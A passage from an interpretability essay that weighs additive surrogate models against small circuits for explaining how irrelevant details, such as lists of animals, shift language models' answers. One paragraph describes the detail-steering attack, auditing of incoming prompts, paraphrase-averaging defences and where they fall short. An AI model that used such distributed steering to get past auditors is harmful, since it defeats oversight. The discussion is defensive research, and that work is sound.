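log-odds = 0.4t + 0.01t²

Expanding the square gives

- main-effect coefficient of feature i = 0.4bᵢ
- interaction coefficient of features i and j = 0.02bᵢbⱼ

Each interaction is therefore 0.125 times the product of the two main effects, so a single constant is enough to predict all 45 interactions from the main effects. In the separate network, a curve in each path would create no interactions, because each path receives only one feature.

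Enumerating all the animal lists gives every coefficient needed for this check. A good match would suggest that the model adds up the animals' effects before a later step responds to the total. It wouldn't prove that the total is represented along one direction in the middle of the network, because separate paths would produce the same pattern if a curved response at the end acted on their sum. This test follows from the algebra above; Boix-Adsera and Tessler report the interactions only as totals for each order.

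### What a circuit could still explain

An additive surrogate for the animal lists has about 2,000 coefficients, but it doesn't explain any of them. A small circuit might explain many of them at once.

For example, Boix-Adsera and Tessler asked Qwen2.5-32B whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms. One list of animals, which included a wasp, a rat, a viper, a locust and a vulture, pushed it towards "yes". Another, which included a penguin, a guinea pig, a humpback whale and a red panda, pushed it towards "no". The first list seems to consist of pests and threatening animals, and the second of animals that people tend to like.

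If the model has an internal feature for something like this, and that feature influences the moral answer, a simple mechanism could produce hundreds of coefficients. This is speculation based on two lists. Boix-Adsera and Tessler's lists for the numbers 5 and 7 have no equally obvious theme.

Interactions are another reason to look for circuits, because an interaction term can account for little variance and still determine the answer. Lindsey and colleagues make a related distinction between "boring" and "interesting" circuits. In an addition problem, many internal features represent that the prompt is about numbers or make numbers more likely in general. The model needs these features, but they don't determine which number it gives.

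An invented version of the calendar task shows how this can affect the additive share. Let m be +1 if the prompt calls for a month and −1 if it doesn't. Let x and y be the choices of two months in the prompt, each coded as +1 or −1, so that June is correct if x and y match and December is correct if they differ.

| Token | Logit |
|---|---|
| "June" | 5m + xy |
| "December" | 5m − xy |
| "the" | 0 |

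The log-odds of "June" against "the" is 5m + xy. The main effect contributes 25 to the variance and the interaction contributes 1, so the additive share is 96%. The log-odds of "June" against "December" is 2xy, which has an additive share of zero. A researcher who made only the first comparison would find nearly additive behaviour and could easily dismiss the interaction, which is the only term that selects the month.

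A well-organised interaction isn't necessarily important either, as Arora and colleagues found when they removed some with little effect.

The two sides disagree more about how much of the behaviour a circuit explains than about whether circuits exist. Chen and colleagues call the circuits they found meaningful and causally relevant, but treat each as one of many ways to do the task. Lindsey and colleagues concede that faithfully describing even a simple response seems to require an "overwhelmingly large" causal graph, which they then simplify.

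Kervadec and colleagues also think circuit research has a future. They recommend testing circuits on the full probability distribution, checking whether the most important edges are enough to reproduce the output, and allowing for redundant paths. They suggest that graph theory, including measures such as centrality and modularity, could also help researchers study dense computation.

### When an additive surrogate is enough

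The mechanism may not matter for some purposes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a pragmatic view in which explanations are surrogate models, judged by how well they support prediction and control. On this view, an explanation depends on three choices: the questions it should answer, the form it may take and the measure of error.

For the animal lists, we might want to predict the log-odds for any list of ten of the 200 animals. The surrogate predicts them with a sum of separate effects, and we judge it by squared error. Within those limits, the surrogate is a good explanation, and a circuit diagram might predict no better.

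An auditor could also use such a surrogate to score incoming prompts and flag those in which an unusual number of small effects point the same way, even if no single part looks suspicious. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest defences such as randomly paraphrasing the text or averaging the model's predictions over equivalent wordings. Additivity gives a reason to expect averaging to work, because the main effects average to zero across random choices of wording. But the averaging has to cover the influential sentences themselves, since rewording only the text around them might leave their effects intact.

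Erramilli proposes a similarly practical rule for interventions on internal components. Under this rule, researchers start with an additive map of the components' effects and test it on new combinations. They add interactions only if the remaining error exceeds the noise and the interactions reliably reduce that error. For refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B, the additive map reached a held-out R² of 0.983, and adding pairwise interactions did not detectably improve it. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the map needed an interaction between attention heads that promote a name and heads that oppose it.

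Small interventions make an additive map look better, but Erramilli shows that dividing the response by a very small change magnifies measurement error. Researchers should therefore test an additive map, or an additive surrogate for prompts, at the scale at which they intend to use it.

Outside its template, a surrogate has clear limits:

- It has no coefficient for a new animal or sentence.
- A new question, a new model or further training requires a new fit.
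- It can't show how the details would interact with text that the experiment kept fixed, such as an instruction to ignore the list.
- It can't show where to change the network to remove an unwanted effect. In the invented examples, one edit would be enough for the shared network, but the separate network would need ten.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. By that definition, an additive surrogate provides no understanding, however accurate it is, because its predictions don't draw on knowledge of the network's mechanisms. Barez and colleagues argue that safety-critical applications require understanding the internal mechanism as well as the behaviour.

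Current circuit methods don't meet this standard either. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the methods could easily have missed something. We can at least measure a surrogate's error on new prompts from its template, but the surrogate tracks only the output it was built to predict. In a small artificial model, Erramilli found that an intervention could improve the target quantity while changing another that should have stayed the same. An auditor who monitored a single log-odds could miss such a side effect.

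### Where the two accounts differ

The small-circuit and dense accounts lead to different predictions about how irrelevant details affect the answer. The predictions below are inferences from the definitions of the two accounts, and neither side has published them. The circuit predictions assume that the details act through a shared internal direction, as in the shared network.

| Test | Small circuit | Dense account |
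|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction found by varying half the details | The other half lose most of their effect | The other half keep most of their effect |
| Start with the strongest components and gradually add the rest | A few components restore most of the shift | The shift returns gradually |
| Add an animal that played no part in finding the mechanism | Its activation along the shared direction predicts its effect | Its effect needs a separate measurement |
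| Edit the network to remove the details' influence | A few edits are enough | Many small edits are necessary |

Redundancy complicates the second and fourth tests, because removing a small circuit may do little damage if a backup takes over. Researchers therefore need to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour as well as whether it is necessary.

A comparison with an untrained network would also help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking interpretability findings against networks with random weights, because many methods produce plausible explanations even for those. If an untrained transformer were just as additive over animal lists, additivity would reveal little about what the model learned in training.

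Both accounts could also be right about different parts of the same model. Many components might read the animals and pass their combined effect through one direction in a middle layer, which then influences the answer through many later components. Tests at a single layer could miss this, so researchers would need to repeat them throughout the network.

Qwen3-4B would be a good model to start with, because Boix-Adsera and Tessler included it in their experiments and Huang and Liu found a neuron in it that affects which number the model chooses. Holding that neuron at its average activation while varying the animals in the prompt would show how much of the animals' influence on the choice between 5 and 7 passes through the neuron.
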